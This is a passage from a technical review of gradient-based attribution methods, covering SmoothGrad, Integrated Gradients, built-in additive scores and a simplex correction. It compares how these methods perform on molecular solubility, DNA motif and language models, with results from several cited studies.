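5. Rank these by their similarity to the original, based on how many small groups of neighbouring atoms they share.

A search for a version of the example molecule that is ten times more soluble might return one with a second hydroxyl in place of the methyl. Wellawatte and colleagues applied MMACE to a network trained on AqSolDB, a larger set of measured solubilities. For the molecule they show, the closest counterfactuals changed an ester group and other non-carbon atoms, which fits known chemistry.

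A valid molecule obeys the rules of bonding, but it may still be too unstable to exist. MMACE does not check for this, so it has a variant that searches PubChem, a database of known compounds. The variant is less likely to return an unstable molecule, but it can find only molecules in the database. Other counterfactual methods provide weaker guarantees. For example, CF-GNNExplainer deletes bonds from the graph and can produce impossible structures.

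These comparisons avoid unreal inputs but don't show how much every atom matters. A counterfactual identifies one change that would be enough to alter the prediction, and it gives no score to the unchanged atoms. Random changes produce only some of the nearby molecules, and matched pairs in a dataset include only molecules that someone has made. The nearest counterfactual may also be quite different from the original. In a study of scents, the one shown for a fatty-smelling compound had a similarity of only 0.47 to the original, where 1 means identical.

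Wellawatte and colleagues think this trade-off is worthwhile because a chemist can act on a short list of changes more easily than on a score for every feature. They acknowledge that a counterfactual is mathematically the same as an adversarial example, an input designed to fool a model. The suggested change may therefore alter the prediction only because of a quirk in the model, and have no effect in the laboratory. Such a counterfactual would still be faithful to the model and could help a developer find the fault.

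### Scores built into the model

Another approach is to design the network so that its prediction is a sum of scores. SEAL, the model that Musiał and colleagues propose, first cuts the molecule into fragments. It uses one set of weights for messages within a fragment and another for messages between fragments. A small network turns each fragment's summed atom vectors into a contribution cᵢ, and the prediction is

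ŷ = c₁ + c₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. The example molecule might get −1.7 for the ring, −0.4 for the methyl, −0.8 for the isopropyl and +1.2 for the hydroxyl. With b = −0.8, the prediction is −2.5.

If no messages passed between fragments, swapping the methyl for another group would change only that group's contribution. Differences between contributions would then equal differences between predictions for real molecules, so two models with the same predictions would also have the same differences between contributions, unlike f and g. SEAL only approximates this, because its training penalises the weights between fragments but does not remove them.

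The penalty also reduces accuracy. On AqSolDB, the average error was 0.41 standard deviations for the best ordinary network and 0.45 for SEAL without the penalty. SEAL's error rose to 0.47 with the mild penalty that Musiał and colleagues selected and to 0.54 with the strongest.

MolLedger gives each atom a score, and the scores sum to the prediction. It computes each score from the atom's vector and a summary of the whole molecule, to keep the accuracy of an ordinary network. On ESOL, its average error was 0.43 log units, against 0.44 for an ordinary network of the same kind. On kinetic solubility, a different laboratory measure, its error was about 10% higher.

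The summary of the whole molecule creates a new problem, because the atom scores can now sum to the prediction without showing which atoms matter. Ji proves that a wide enough MolLedger can represent any property while dividing the prediction among the atoms in any positive proportions. For example, one version could give each of the 11 atoms in the example molecule about −0.23, including the oxygen, and the scores would still sum exactly to −2.5.

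Ji therefore adds a training term that favors scores that track a textbook estimate of how strongly each atom prefers oil to water. Without this term, the error on ESOL was lower, at 0.38. The term makes the scores more plausible, but it can impose a pattern that has little to do with the property being predicted. For kinetic solubility, the correlation between the textbook estimate and the measured values was only 0.17.

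### Comparisons with gradient methods

Musiał and colleagues compared SEAL with five gradient-based methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and Ji compared MolLedger with Integrated Gradients and GradCAM. Neither study included SmoothGrad, so we have no direct evidence on whether SEAL or MolLedger explains solubility predictions better than input noise does.

Musiał and colleagues' results for solubility are mixed. In one test, they blanked the 10% of atoms with the highest scores, so a larger change in the prediction is better. SEAL's predictions changed by 0.78, while an ordinary network's changed by 0.95 when the plain gradient chose the atoms and by 0.42 when Integrated Gradients did. In the other test, they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, so a smaller change is better. SEAL's predictions changed by 0.64, compared with 5 or more for the other methods. But those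 methods explained a different network. SEAL's predictions may change less whenever atoms are blanked, which would help it in the second test whether or not its scores are faithful.

On a heart-toxicity task, SEAL does no better than the gradient methods when all are tested by blanking input atoms. Keeping only the top 10% of atoms changes the predicted class of 49% of molecules for SEAL and for every gradient method. SEAL's much lower reported figure of 9% matches a version of the test that sets its fragment contributions to zero directly. That version avoids unreal molecules, but it checks little more than whether the contributions add up to the prediction.

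Musiał and colleagues also asked chemists which of nine maps best showed the atoms that make a compound soluble. SEAL received the most votes for 14 of 19 compounds, so experts at least find its maps plausible.

Ji's main test uses matched pairs from the data, so it involves no masked molecules. If two molecules share a core and differ in one group, a useful explanation should credit the difference in solubility to that group. The results for ESOL are:

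| Method | Share of the change credited to the shared core | Error in explaining the measured difference (log units) |
|---|---|---|
| MolLedger | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 4.01 |
| GradCAM | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| WISP | 0.35 | 2.80 |

Integrated Gradients assigns the least credit to the core but has by far the largest error, probably because of its baseline, a graph of the same shape with all-zero embeddings. Molecules of different shapes have different baselines. If adding a group raises the baseline's prediction by 4, the attributions must total 4 less, and most of this reduction seems to fall on the new group, which also makes the core's share look small. The error therefore reflects a poor fit between this baseline and comparisons across molecules, and doesn't show that the method scores atoms within one molecule incorrectly. WISP is also at a disadvantage, since its scores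 are averages over many replacements and aren't designed to add up.

Ji also shows a pair of molecules in which replacing a greasy, sulfur-containing ring with a nitrile, a small polar group, raises the kinetic solubility. For the same network, Integrated Gradients scored both groups positive and GradCAM scored both negative. Only MolLedger and WISP scored every atom of the ring negative and every atom of the nitrile positive. MolLedger's training had rewarded that pattern, but WISP produced it by comparing the network's predictions for valid molecules.

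## DNA sequences: removing the part of the gradient that no sequence supports

In DNA, unlike in a molecule, replacing any letter with any other still gives a valid sequence, so real alternatives are always available for comparison. Biologists still use gradients heavily. They train networks to predict, for example, whether a particular protein will bind to a stretch of DNA, then use attribution maps to find the short patterns, called motifs, that the network has learned to recognise. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) argues that part of the gradient in these maps is noise that the data never constrained, and shows how to remove it with one line of code.

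### The simplex

A network reads each position of a DNA sequence as a one-hot vector (x, y, z, w), with one entry each for A, C, G and T. The four entries of a real letter always satisfy

x + y + z + w = 1

The points that satisfy this equation and have no negative entries form a simplex. For four letters, the simplex is a solid tetrahedron with one letter at each corner. The tetrahedron has three dimensions, but the network accepts any four numbers, so its input space has one extra direction. This direction, n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), raises all four entries equally and is perpendicular to the simplex.

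Every training and test sequence lies on the simplex, so we can't learn from the data how the network behaves along n. Suppose the first layer multiplies the four entries at some position by four weights and then adds a constant. Raising all four weights by 5 and lowering the constant by 5 doesn't change the layer's output for a real letter, because exactly one of its entries is 1 and the others are 0. But it adds 5 to the derivative of that output with respect to each entry. The change therefore alters the network's gradients without affecting its accuracy.

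The random starting weights partly determine which version training produces. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger starting weights left a larger part of the gradient pointing off the simplex, much as we would expect from the theorem about two-layer networks.

### Subtracting the mean

The correction keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the simplex and removes the part along n. If G is the gradient at one position, then

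G_corrected = G − (G · n) n

Because n has length 1, (G · n) n is the part of G that points along n. If μ is the mean of G's four entries, then G · n = ½ × 4μ = 2μ, and multiplying this by n gives (μ, μ, μ, μ). The correction therefore subtracts the mean from each entry of G.

Here is an invented position where the letter present is G:

| | A | C | G (present) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
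| Corrected gradient (mean of 0.5 subtracted) | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Gradient times input keeps only the entry for the letter present, so the score of this G changes from 0.3 to −0.2. The negative score makes more sense because, according to the gradient, replacing the G with another letter would raise the output on average. A would raise it by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and T by 0.4, while C would lower it by 0.2.

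The correction subtracts the same number from every entry, so it changes the letters' scores but not the differences between them. The estimated effect of replacing one letter with another therefore stays the same.

The larger the angle α between the gradient and the simplex, the more of the gradient the correction removes. The sine of α is G · n divided by the length of G. In the example this is 1.0/1.18, so α is 58 degrees. The correction tends to be largest at positions like this one, where all four entries of the gradient have the same sign.

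### The test with planted motifs

Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted known motifs in them. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs recognised by five particular proteins. The negative class drew from a pool that also included 100 other motifs. They trained four convolutional networks, which slide pattern detectors along the sequence, to tell the classes apart, and repeated the training of each network from 50 random initialisations. They then applied the correction to four attribution methods:

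| Method | Settings | Where it evaluates the network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One gradient | At the real sequence |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 points from an all-zero baseline | Off the simplex, except at the end of the path |
| SmoothGrad | 25 noisy copies, σ = 0.1 | Off the simplex |
| Expected gradients | Integrated Gradients averaged over 10 shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines | On the simplex, mostly between letters |

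The correction consistently brought the maps from all four methods closer to the planted motifs. The researchers describe the improvement as substantial. In an earlier version of the work, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, which covered the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, Majdandzic and Koo (2021) called it "small, but significant".

They measured closeness in three ways, one of which, cosine similarity, was certain to improve. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the attribution map and the true map, divided by the product of their lengths. The true map is each letter's probability in the motif minus 0.25, so its four entries at each position sum to zero and it has no component off the simplex. The correction therefore leaves the dot product unchanged and reduces the length of the attribution map, so a positive similarity has to rise, whatever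 the network has learned. The other two measures, the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves, use only the score of the letter present. Gains on these two measures were not guaranteed, so they are better evidence that the removed component was noise.

By the same geometry, the correction can raise cosine similarity at a single position by at most 1 − cos α, which is 0.13 at 30 degrees and 0.5 at 60 degrees. Majdandzic and Koo found that most motif positions with large angles came close to this limit, but most angles were small. The angles varied more outside the motifs, where the correction reduced spurious scores.

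For one of the deeper networks, the 2023 paper gives the share of positions in each map whose gradients leave the simplex at a large angle. The last column below shows the shares for directions chosen completely at random in four dimensions:

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions | Share for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
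| More than 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that large angles are common but that the learned function still mostly follows the simplex. The second conclusion looks weaker because random directions also produce mostly small angles, since three of the four dimensions lie along the simplex. The motifs do show some sign of alignment. In the 2021 study, the angles there had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees, compared with 32 for random directions.

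### An average of 50 networks as a stand-in for the truth

Nobody knows the correct gradient map for real DNA, so Majdandzic and colleagues used an average map as a substitute. Using ten datasets that record where proteins bind in a human cell line, they trained 50 versions of each type of network, with different starting weights and slightly different numbers of pattern detectors, and averaged their gradient maps. They then measured how far a single network's map was from this average before and after the correction. Larger angles went with larger improvements, both at motif-like positions and elsewhere.

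The reasoning is the same as for averaging over weights, but it is more convincing here than for BayesGrad because each of the 50 networks had its own training run. Averaging would not remove an error that all 50 share, though, and any real peculiarity of a single network counts as an error in this comparison. The comparison also favours the correction, because if the average map has almost no component off the simplex, removing that component from a single map will bring the two closer almost automatically.

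Majdandzic and colleagues also looked at published types of network that predict how strongly a sequence boosts gene activity or how accessible the DNA is in different cells. They show corrected maps with cleaner motifs, but they chose these examples because the angles were large and the results looked compelling. They acknowledge that the correction can be subtle in individual cases, because many large angles occur at positions with low scores.

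### Why averaging over noise can leave the component in place

The gains for SmoothGrad suggest that its noise had not already removed the off-simplex component. SmoothGrad averages the slopes at the noisy copies, not their positions, and the slope can be the same on both sides of the simplex. The component can therefore remain after averaging, even though the noise has a mean of zero and moves the input off the simplex equally often in both directions.

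Suppose we add c(x + y + z + w − 1) to a network's output, where x, y, z and w are the four entries for one position. The term is zero for every real letter. Because it is linear, its derivative with respect to each entry is c everywhere, so it still adds c to each entry of the gradient after averaging over noisy copies, regardless of the number of copies or the noise level. Subtracting the mean of the four gradient entries removes this contribution.

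Noise does help when the off-simplex slope changes sign over short distances, as the ripple in the worked example does. This may be common in image classifiers. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022)

 reports that the part of an attribution pointing away from realistic images looks like random noise, and that SmoothGrad brings attributions closer to the directions in which real images vary. The images in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* include handwritten digits, small photographs and medical scans, all of which vary far more smoothly than DNA letters do.

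As with molecules, the noise also moves the input farther away than the nearest other real sequences. For a 200-letter sequence and σ = 0.1, the noise vector's typical length is 2.8, twice the distance to a sequence with one letter changed.

Anyone using SmoothGrad on DNA can correct the finished map once, because subtracting the mean from the averaged gradient gives the same result as averaging the corrected gradients. The version that Akita and colleagues used averages the gradients' lengths instead, so the correction has to come before taking each length.

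### The inside of the simplex is empty too

The correction guarantees little, as the three-type atom shows. For the model g, which agrees with f on every real atom, subtracting the mean changes the gradient at type 1 from (−1, 3, 4) to (−3, 1, 2). The estimated effects of switching types stay the same, so they still have the wrong sign, and the score of type 1 gets worse, falling from −1 to −3.

The correction fails because g differs from f on the simplex as well as off it. At (½, ½, 0), halfway between types 1 and 2, f returns 1 and g returns 2.5. This point is on the simplex because its entries sum to 1, but real data occupy only the corners, since no atom is half one type and half another.

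Majdandzic and colleagues describe the component along the simplex as supported by data because the four entries can represent probabilities. Under that interpretation, (½, ½, 0, 0) means that the position is A in half of a set of sequences and C in the other half. This is a standard way to summarise many sequences, but a network trained on individual sequences has never received such an input. The correction removes one direction, in which the data do not constrain the output. It keeps three directions in which the data constrain the output only at the corners of the simplex.

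Training could constrain the network's output between valid inputs. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest exploring mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For the three-type atom, mixup would push the output at (½, ½, 0) towards 1, the average of the scores for types 1 and 2, and so favour f over g.

### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis avoids the problem by running the network only on valid sequences. It replaces each letter in turn with each of the other three and records the change in the output. A 200-letter sequence takes 3 × 200 = 600 runs, plus one for the original. The network's behaviour on other inputs, on or off the simplex, doesn't affect the scores, so f and g would get identical results.

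Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, showed how the two approaches are related. The gradient's estimate for replacing letter b₀ with letter b is

change in output ≈ ∂F/∂x_b − ∂F/∂x_b₀

Biologists usually turn the measured changes into a map by subtracting their mean at each position. Doing the same with the estimates gives exactly the corrected gradient. The correction can therefore be understood as a quick approximation to mutagenesis that needs only one gradient, without reference to the simplex. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* derives the same estimate for RNA and warns that it fails where the output has levelled off.

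Sasse and colleagues then ran a large-scale version of the check that g fails. Their network predicts how accessible a 251-letter stretch of DNA is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. Across 741,798 maps, the estimated and actual effects of substitutions had an average correlation of 0.7, and the uncorrected gradient consistently did worse. This supports the correction more strongly than agreement with motifs does, because it compares the gradient with the network's own outputs. It also suggests that trained DNA networks are more like f than g, although a correlation of 0.7 means the estimates account for only about half the variation.

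Sasse and colleagues consider this good enough because mutagenesis maps from retrained copies of the network had an average correlation of only 0.58 with each other. That standard is reasonable for someone studying biology, who could have used any of the copies. It is less relevant to someone explaining one network's prediction, for whom differences between copies are not errors.

The agreement also changed during training. It peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network's predictions were most accurate. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network first learned simple effects that add up and later learned interactions between letters, which a gradient at one point can't capture. If so, the accurate networks that biologists most want to use are also harder to explain with gradients.

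The approximation's speed matters mainly for long inputs, so there is little reason to settle for it at 200 letters. For ten sequences of 251 letters, mutagenesis took 3.3 seconds and the approximation took 0.13. For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, they took 6,127 seconds and 0.75 seconds.

### What single substitutions miss

If a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough for the protein to bind, changing a letter in one copy may have no effect. Mutagenesis then gives both copies scores near zero, although destroying both would change the prediction. Sasse and colleagues compare this with switching off a gene whose function a related gene can take over.

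Testing combinations of substitutions quickly becomes impractical, as *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* points out. A 200-letter sequence has 179,100 possible double substitutions and more than 35 million triple ones.

One solution is to sample, as SQUID does. This method, introduced in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2023), runs the network on 100,000 variants of a sequence, each with about 10% of its letters changed at random. It then fits a simpler model that adds up a separate effect for each letter and uses a curve to convert the total into a prediction. The curve allows for outputs that level off. For example, in one seven-letter binding site, nearly any combination of two or more mutations reduced the prediction almost to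 its background level, so further mutations could lower it only slightly.

SQUID is a discrete counterpart to SmoothGrad. Both amount to fitting a simple model to the network's outputs around an input, but SQUID's neighbouring points are all valid sequences. Seitz and colleagues compared the two on a network that predicts where a human protein binds, using its weights from early in training and from much later, after it had fitted the training data almost perfectly. Across 100 sequences, SQUID's maps changed much less between the two stages than those of SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, though some of the change in the other maps may reflect real changes in the network. SQUID also fits a more flexible model and uses far more runs of the network, so its greater stability doesn't come only from avoiding invalid sequences.

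### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Using real sequences doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared mutagenesis, Integrated Gradients and three other methods on three large DNA models, though they tested neither SmoothGrad nor the correction. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. When they masked the highest-scoring letters, mutagenesis and Integrated Gradients were relatively faithful, but neither was consistently best. For two of the five proteins, SP1 and TBP, each method's highest-scoring regions almost never overlapped the known binding sites. Since SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C and TBP in regions rich in A and T, the models may have relied on the overall mix of letters instead, in which case even a faithful map would miss the binding sites.

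The choice of test can also favour one method over another. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) replaces the straight line of Integrated Gradients with a path through genetic profiles observed in real people. A test that resets one genetic variant at a time favours methods that score variants independently, while a test that moves each altered profile to the nearest observed one favours the new method. The study therefore reports both tests and gives more weight to the first, which is biased against its own method.

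The clearest evidence for input noise comes from Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, and added 400 artificial variants with known effects. Adding SmoothGrad to four attribution methods raised the share of artificial variants ranked in the top 1% by about 0.16 on average. It also raised precision by about 0.06, which they estimated using decoy variants that had no effect.

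These inputs are discrete, since a person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant. But copy numbers have an order, and each variant takes up a single input number, so there is no required sum that noise could break. If each extra copy adds a little to a person's predicted height, a value of 1.1 copies has an obvious interpretation, while a mixture of A and C does not. Reynolds and Pan also averaged the size of each variant's score over about 33,000 people, so their result shows that noise can improve a ranking for a whole population. It does not show that noise improves the explanation of one person's prediction.

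## Adding noise to word embeddings in translation and text classification

The strongest evidence that input noise can improve the explanation of a single prediction comes from machine translation. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) added noise to a sentence's word embeddings, and the smoothed gradients showed much more accurately which source word each translated word came from. Later tests on other text models gave mixed results.

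### Word alignment in translation models

A word alignment links each word of a translation to the source word or words it translates, such as "we" to the German "wir". Researchers can compare attributions with links that people have marked by hand.

Ding and colleagues trained three types of network to translate between English and German, French or Romanian, in both directions: a convolutional network, an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and a Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. They made each network produce a human reference translation. For every word in it, they scored the source words by gradient times input, using that word's probability as the output. They took the highest-scoring source words as the predicted links.

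For SmoothGrad, they used 30 noisy copies and σ = 0.15, which they chose by testing the Transformer on 30 German–English sentences and kept for everything else. They added the noise to the embeddings instead of the one-hot vectors to introduce more randomness for each word. Their method uses only the one-hot entry for the word present, and noise on that number would just lengthen or shorten the word's embedding. Noise on all the entries would have introduced too much randomness. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, it would add a random multiple of every row in the embedding table, and at σ = 0.15 the total would be about 0.15 × √30,000 = 26 times as long as a typical embedding.

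The standard measure of accuracy is the alignment error rate. If A is the set of predicted links, S the links that annotators consider certain, and P the links they consider at least possible, it is

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A perfect alignment scores 0. These are the averages over the six translation directions, in percent:

| Source of the alignment | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
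|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 34.9 | 42.7 | 51.9 |
| Attention weights, averaged over noise | 36.1 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Gradient times input | 33.0 | 48.4 | 74.6 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 27.7 | 33.5 | 36.3 |

Smoothing the gradient lowered the error for every network in every translation direction, including when the networks generated their own translations and an automatic tool supplied the reference links. The convolutional network's average error of 27.7 is close to the 27.0 of fast-align, a program built for alignment. Averaging attention weights over the same noise made them slightly worse, so adding noise does not improve every score.

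The Transformer's result stands out because its plain gradient did much worse than its attention weights. That gradient is computed on the real sentence, so using only real inputs doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Ding and colleagues suggest that the Transformer is so nonlinear that the slope at one point is a poor measure of a word's overall importance. In one German sentence, "wir" scored very low for "we" without noise and highest with it.

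Using a probability as the output may also have helped. The gradient of a probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A noisy copy with p near 0.5 can therefore count about 25 times as much in the average as one with p near 0.99. This fits the conjecture of Bykov and colleagues that SmoothGrad works partly through copies near the decision boundary.

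The benefit depended on keeping the signs of the derivatives. When Ding and colleagues used an older score, the average absolute value of a word's derivatives, smoothing reduced the Transformer's error from 49.0 to 36.0 but left the LSTM's almost unchanged and raised the convolutional network's from 36.4 to 37.9. In an example with the Transformer, a noise level of σ = 0.05 was too small to help much, and σ = 0.3 made the alignment almost random.

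These results are evidence against the claim that gradients at unreal inputs are useless. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a translation model may rely on words that no annotator would link to the translated word, such as a neighbouring word that settles an ambiguous meaning. Ding and colleagues advise against using alignment to benchmark attribution methods, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They also did not compare adding noise with substituting real words, so the experiment does not show that noise is the best way to explore inputs close to a sentence.

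### Agreement in language models

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021), used a task with clearer answers. A sentence that begins "the consultant that loves the parents" needs a singular verb next, because its subject is "consultant". When the network predicts "singular", the attribution should therefore score "consultant" above "parents", and when it wrongly predicts "plural", it should score "parents" higher. Ding and Koehn ran the same test on pronouns, where the network predicts "he" or "she" from the people mentioned earlier. They replaced each network's final layer with one that predicts only number or gender, so that other influences on the choice of word would not affect the scores.

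They also tested faithfulness indirectly, by checking whether the attributions stayed the same after changes that shouldn't affect how the network makes its predictions. One change replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" with "woman". The other replaced the network with a smaller one trained to imitate it. They measured agreement by correlating the words' scores before and after each change.

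The networks were an LSTM, a Transformer and a QRNN, which is a faster relative of the LSTM. SmoothGrad used 30 copies, with a noise variance of 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. The table shows averages over the datasets:

| Test | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with the right noun on top | LSTM | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
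| | QRNN | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | Transformer | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Correlation after swapping nouns | LSTM | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| | QRNN | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| | Transformer | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the smaller network | LSTM | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | QRNN | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| | Transformer | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

On the Transformer, SmoothGrad was the best of the three methods in every test. On the two older designs, it usually picked out the right noun more often than the plain gradient did, but its scores were no more consistent for the LSTM and much less consistent for the QRNN. Checking only whether the maps seemed sensible would have missed these problems with consistency. Consistency is a limited measure of faithfulness, though, because a score that depended only on a word's position would pass both consistency tests perfectly.

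The larger and smaller Transformers learned to give similar outputs on real text, much as f and g agree on real atoms, but their training didn't require them to agree at embeddings between those of real words. Their plain gradients had a correlation of 0.19, while their smoothed gradients reached 0.62. Averaging over unreal embeddings therefore recovered something these Transformers shared, whereas for the QRNNs it mostly removed what little agreement there was. Ding and Koehn conclude that researchers should test an attribution method on the exact model they want to explain.

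### Text classification

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) built the *QUACKIE* classification benchmark from question-answering data. The question is fixed, and the classifier decides whether a passage contains the answer. If the passage does, the sentence with the answer should get the highest score.

This target depends less on human opinion than word alignments do, and Rychener and colleagues checked it by removing text from the models' input. On the main dataset, removing the answer sentence lowered the predicted probability that the passage contained an answer by 0.62 for one model and 0.70 for the other, while removing everything else lowered it by only 0.03 and 0.04.

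They added up the scores of the tokens in each sentence and recorded how often the correct sentence came first. The averages over five collections of text, in percent, are:

| Method | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 67.6 | 88.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.2 | 83.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 56.8 | 87.8 |
| Random order | 22.3 | 22.5 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are also Transformers, but SmoothGrad did not help them as it had helped the earlier ones. It made the explanations clearly worse for RoBERTa and hardly changed them for ALBERT. Rychener and colleagues suggest that adding up scores within a sentence already averages out much of the fluctuation. That would explain why SmoothGrad did not improve the explanations, but not why it made RoBERTa's worse. The study used only five noisy copies, so sampling error may account for some of the decline.

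They also scored tokens in an unusual way. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, they added up a token's derivatives, which estimates the effect of raising every number in its embedding by the same amount. That change doesn't move the embedding towards any particular word. Gradient times input, which Ding and colleagues used, at least estimates the effect of a change along the word's own embedding.

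Noise made almost no difference in a test on film reviews. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked people to mark the words that showed whether each of 100 reviews was positive or negative, and compared their choices with attributions for BERT, another Transformer. They gave the annotators seven sets of instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the plain gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.42, and SmoothGrad between 0.40 and 0.43. The test measured only plausibility, and it averaged the lengths of the gradients, so opposite signs could not cancel.

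### Recent uses in large language models

More recent studies use attributions as a tool and compare attribution methods mainly as a check. *GrAInS* uses attributions to adjust a language model's behaviour without retraining it. From 50 examples, it finds the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer and the three that most favour the other answer. It replaces each group with a neutral baseline, records how the model's internal activations change, and turns these changes into a correction for later inputs.

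With Llama-3.1-8B, the average accuracy on three tests of truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a supplied text was 50.1% without correction. It rose to 52.8% with random tokens, 55.4% with the plain gradient, 58.2% with SmoothGrad and 59.8% with Integrated Gradients. Adding noise therefore improved on the plain gradient, but Integrated Gradients was the most reliable method overall. SmoothGrad beat it on only one of the three tests, by 0.2 percentage points.

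The procedure may favour Integrated Gradients because the next step replaces tokens with a baseline, and Integrated Gradients estimates the effect of moving from a baseline to the actual tokens. The test also measures how useful the chosen tokens are for changing the model, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) used language models to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They asked which words mattered for this prediction and which mattered for predicting the next word. They mainly used Integrated Gradients and repeated the analysis with gradient times input and with a version of SmoothGrad that averages Integrated Gradients over five noisy copies.

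All three methods supported the main findings that the two tasks relied on largely different words and that next-word prediction depended more on grammar. But for Llama3.2-1B, importance rose and fell with distance from the latest word under the first two methods and not under SmoothGrad. For three other models, the beginning of the text mattered more for brain activity than for the next word with SmoothGrad, the reverse of the general finding.

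Proietti and colleagues conclude that the rise and fall in Llama3.2-1B is not a stable feature of the model. SmoothGrad alone could not establish this, because averaging can also remove a real pattern. The pattern also disappeared with other stories and with shorter texts, which strengthens their conclusion. However, they approximated the integral with 20 points for Integrated Gradients but only five for SmoothGrad, so the comparison does not test the effect of noise alone.

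### How far noise moves a word

Neither *GrAInS* nor the studies by Rychener and colleagues and by Proietti and colleagues report σ, so we can't tell how far their noise moved each token relative to the distances between the embeddings of real tokens.

*LLaCO* (2026) measured the angles between token embeddings in several pretrained language models and found an average cosine between 0.016 and 0.030, so most pairs are almost at right angles. Two such embeddings of equal length are about √2 times that length apart. Typical pairs of tokens are therefore arranged much like one-hot vectors, although related tokens can be closer together.

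*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) approximated each embedding by a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, and found that the weights for most tokens were similar across language models. The directions from a word to its neighbours thus seem to reflect something about language, but random noise mostly points in other directions. In LLaMA-2-7B, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers, the component of the noise along the directions to a token's ten nearest neighbours is only about √(10/4,096), or 5%, as long as the whole noise vector.

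Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, measured how often noise moves a token's embedding closer to another token's embedding than to its own original one. They scaled the noise with a parameter α. In a text of L tokens, the noise added to each token has a length of about α/√(3L). Across 5,200 texts, no token's nearest neighbour changed at α values up to 15, but some did at 25 and above. For a text of 100 tokens, the noise lengths at α = 15 and α = 25 are about 0.87 and 1.44.

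By comparison, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 would add noise of length 0.15 × √4,096 = 9.6 to each LLaMA-2-7B token, nearly seven times the length at which some tokens began to change neighbours. A noise level that suits photographs or a small translation model can be far too high for a large language model. One level may not suit all language models either. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plotted the distances between tokens in five models, and only Mistral's distribution had a second peak.

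Jain and colleagues interpret the rarity of changes as a sign that the noise stays within a token's own region. But as with one-hot atoms, the original token can remain the nearest even when the noisy embedding is far from it. If a token's nearest neighbour is 10σ away, the noisy embedding is closer to that neighbour than to the original only about once in 3.5 million draws. In 4,096 dimensions, however, the noise is 64σ long, more than six times the distance to the neighbour.

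The correction that helped with DNA has no counterpart here. LLaMA-2's 32,000 embeddings normally span all 4,096 dimensions, so there is no unused direction to remove. Even so, almost all of the space between the embeddings contains no real tokens.

### Models trained with noisy embeddings

Some language models have been trained on noisy embeddings, which is one reply to the objection that such embeddings don't correspond to real words. NEFTune, proposed by Jain and colleagues, adds noise to the embeddings while a pretrained model learns to follow instructions. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, it draws every noise value uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where α sets the noise strength. The target responses stay the same, and the noise is turned off after training.

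Jain and colleagues tested NEFTune by having GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-2-7B with those of an older OpenAI model. Training with noise raised the share of comparisons that LLaMA-2 won from 29.8% to 64.7%. Freezing the embedding table during this training barely changed the gain, so the benefit comes mainly from changes in the rest of the network. Gaussian noise, the kind SmoothGrad uses, worked nearly as well as uniform noise.

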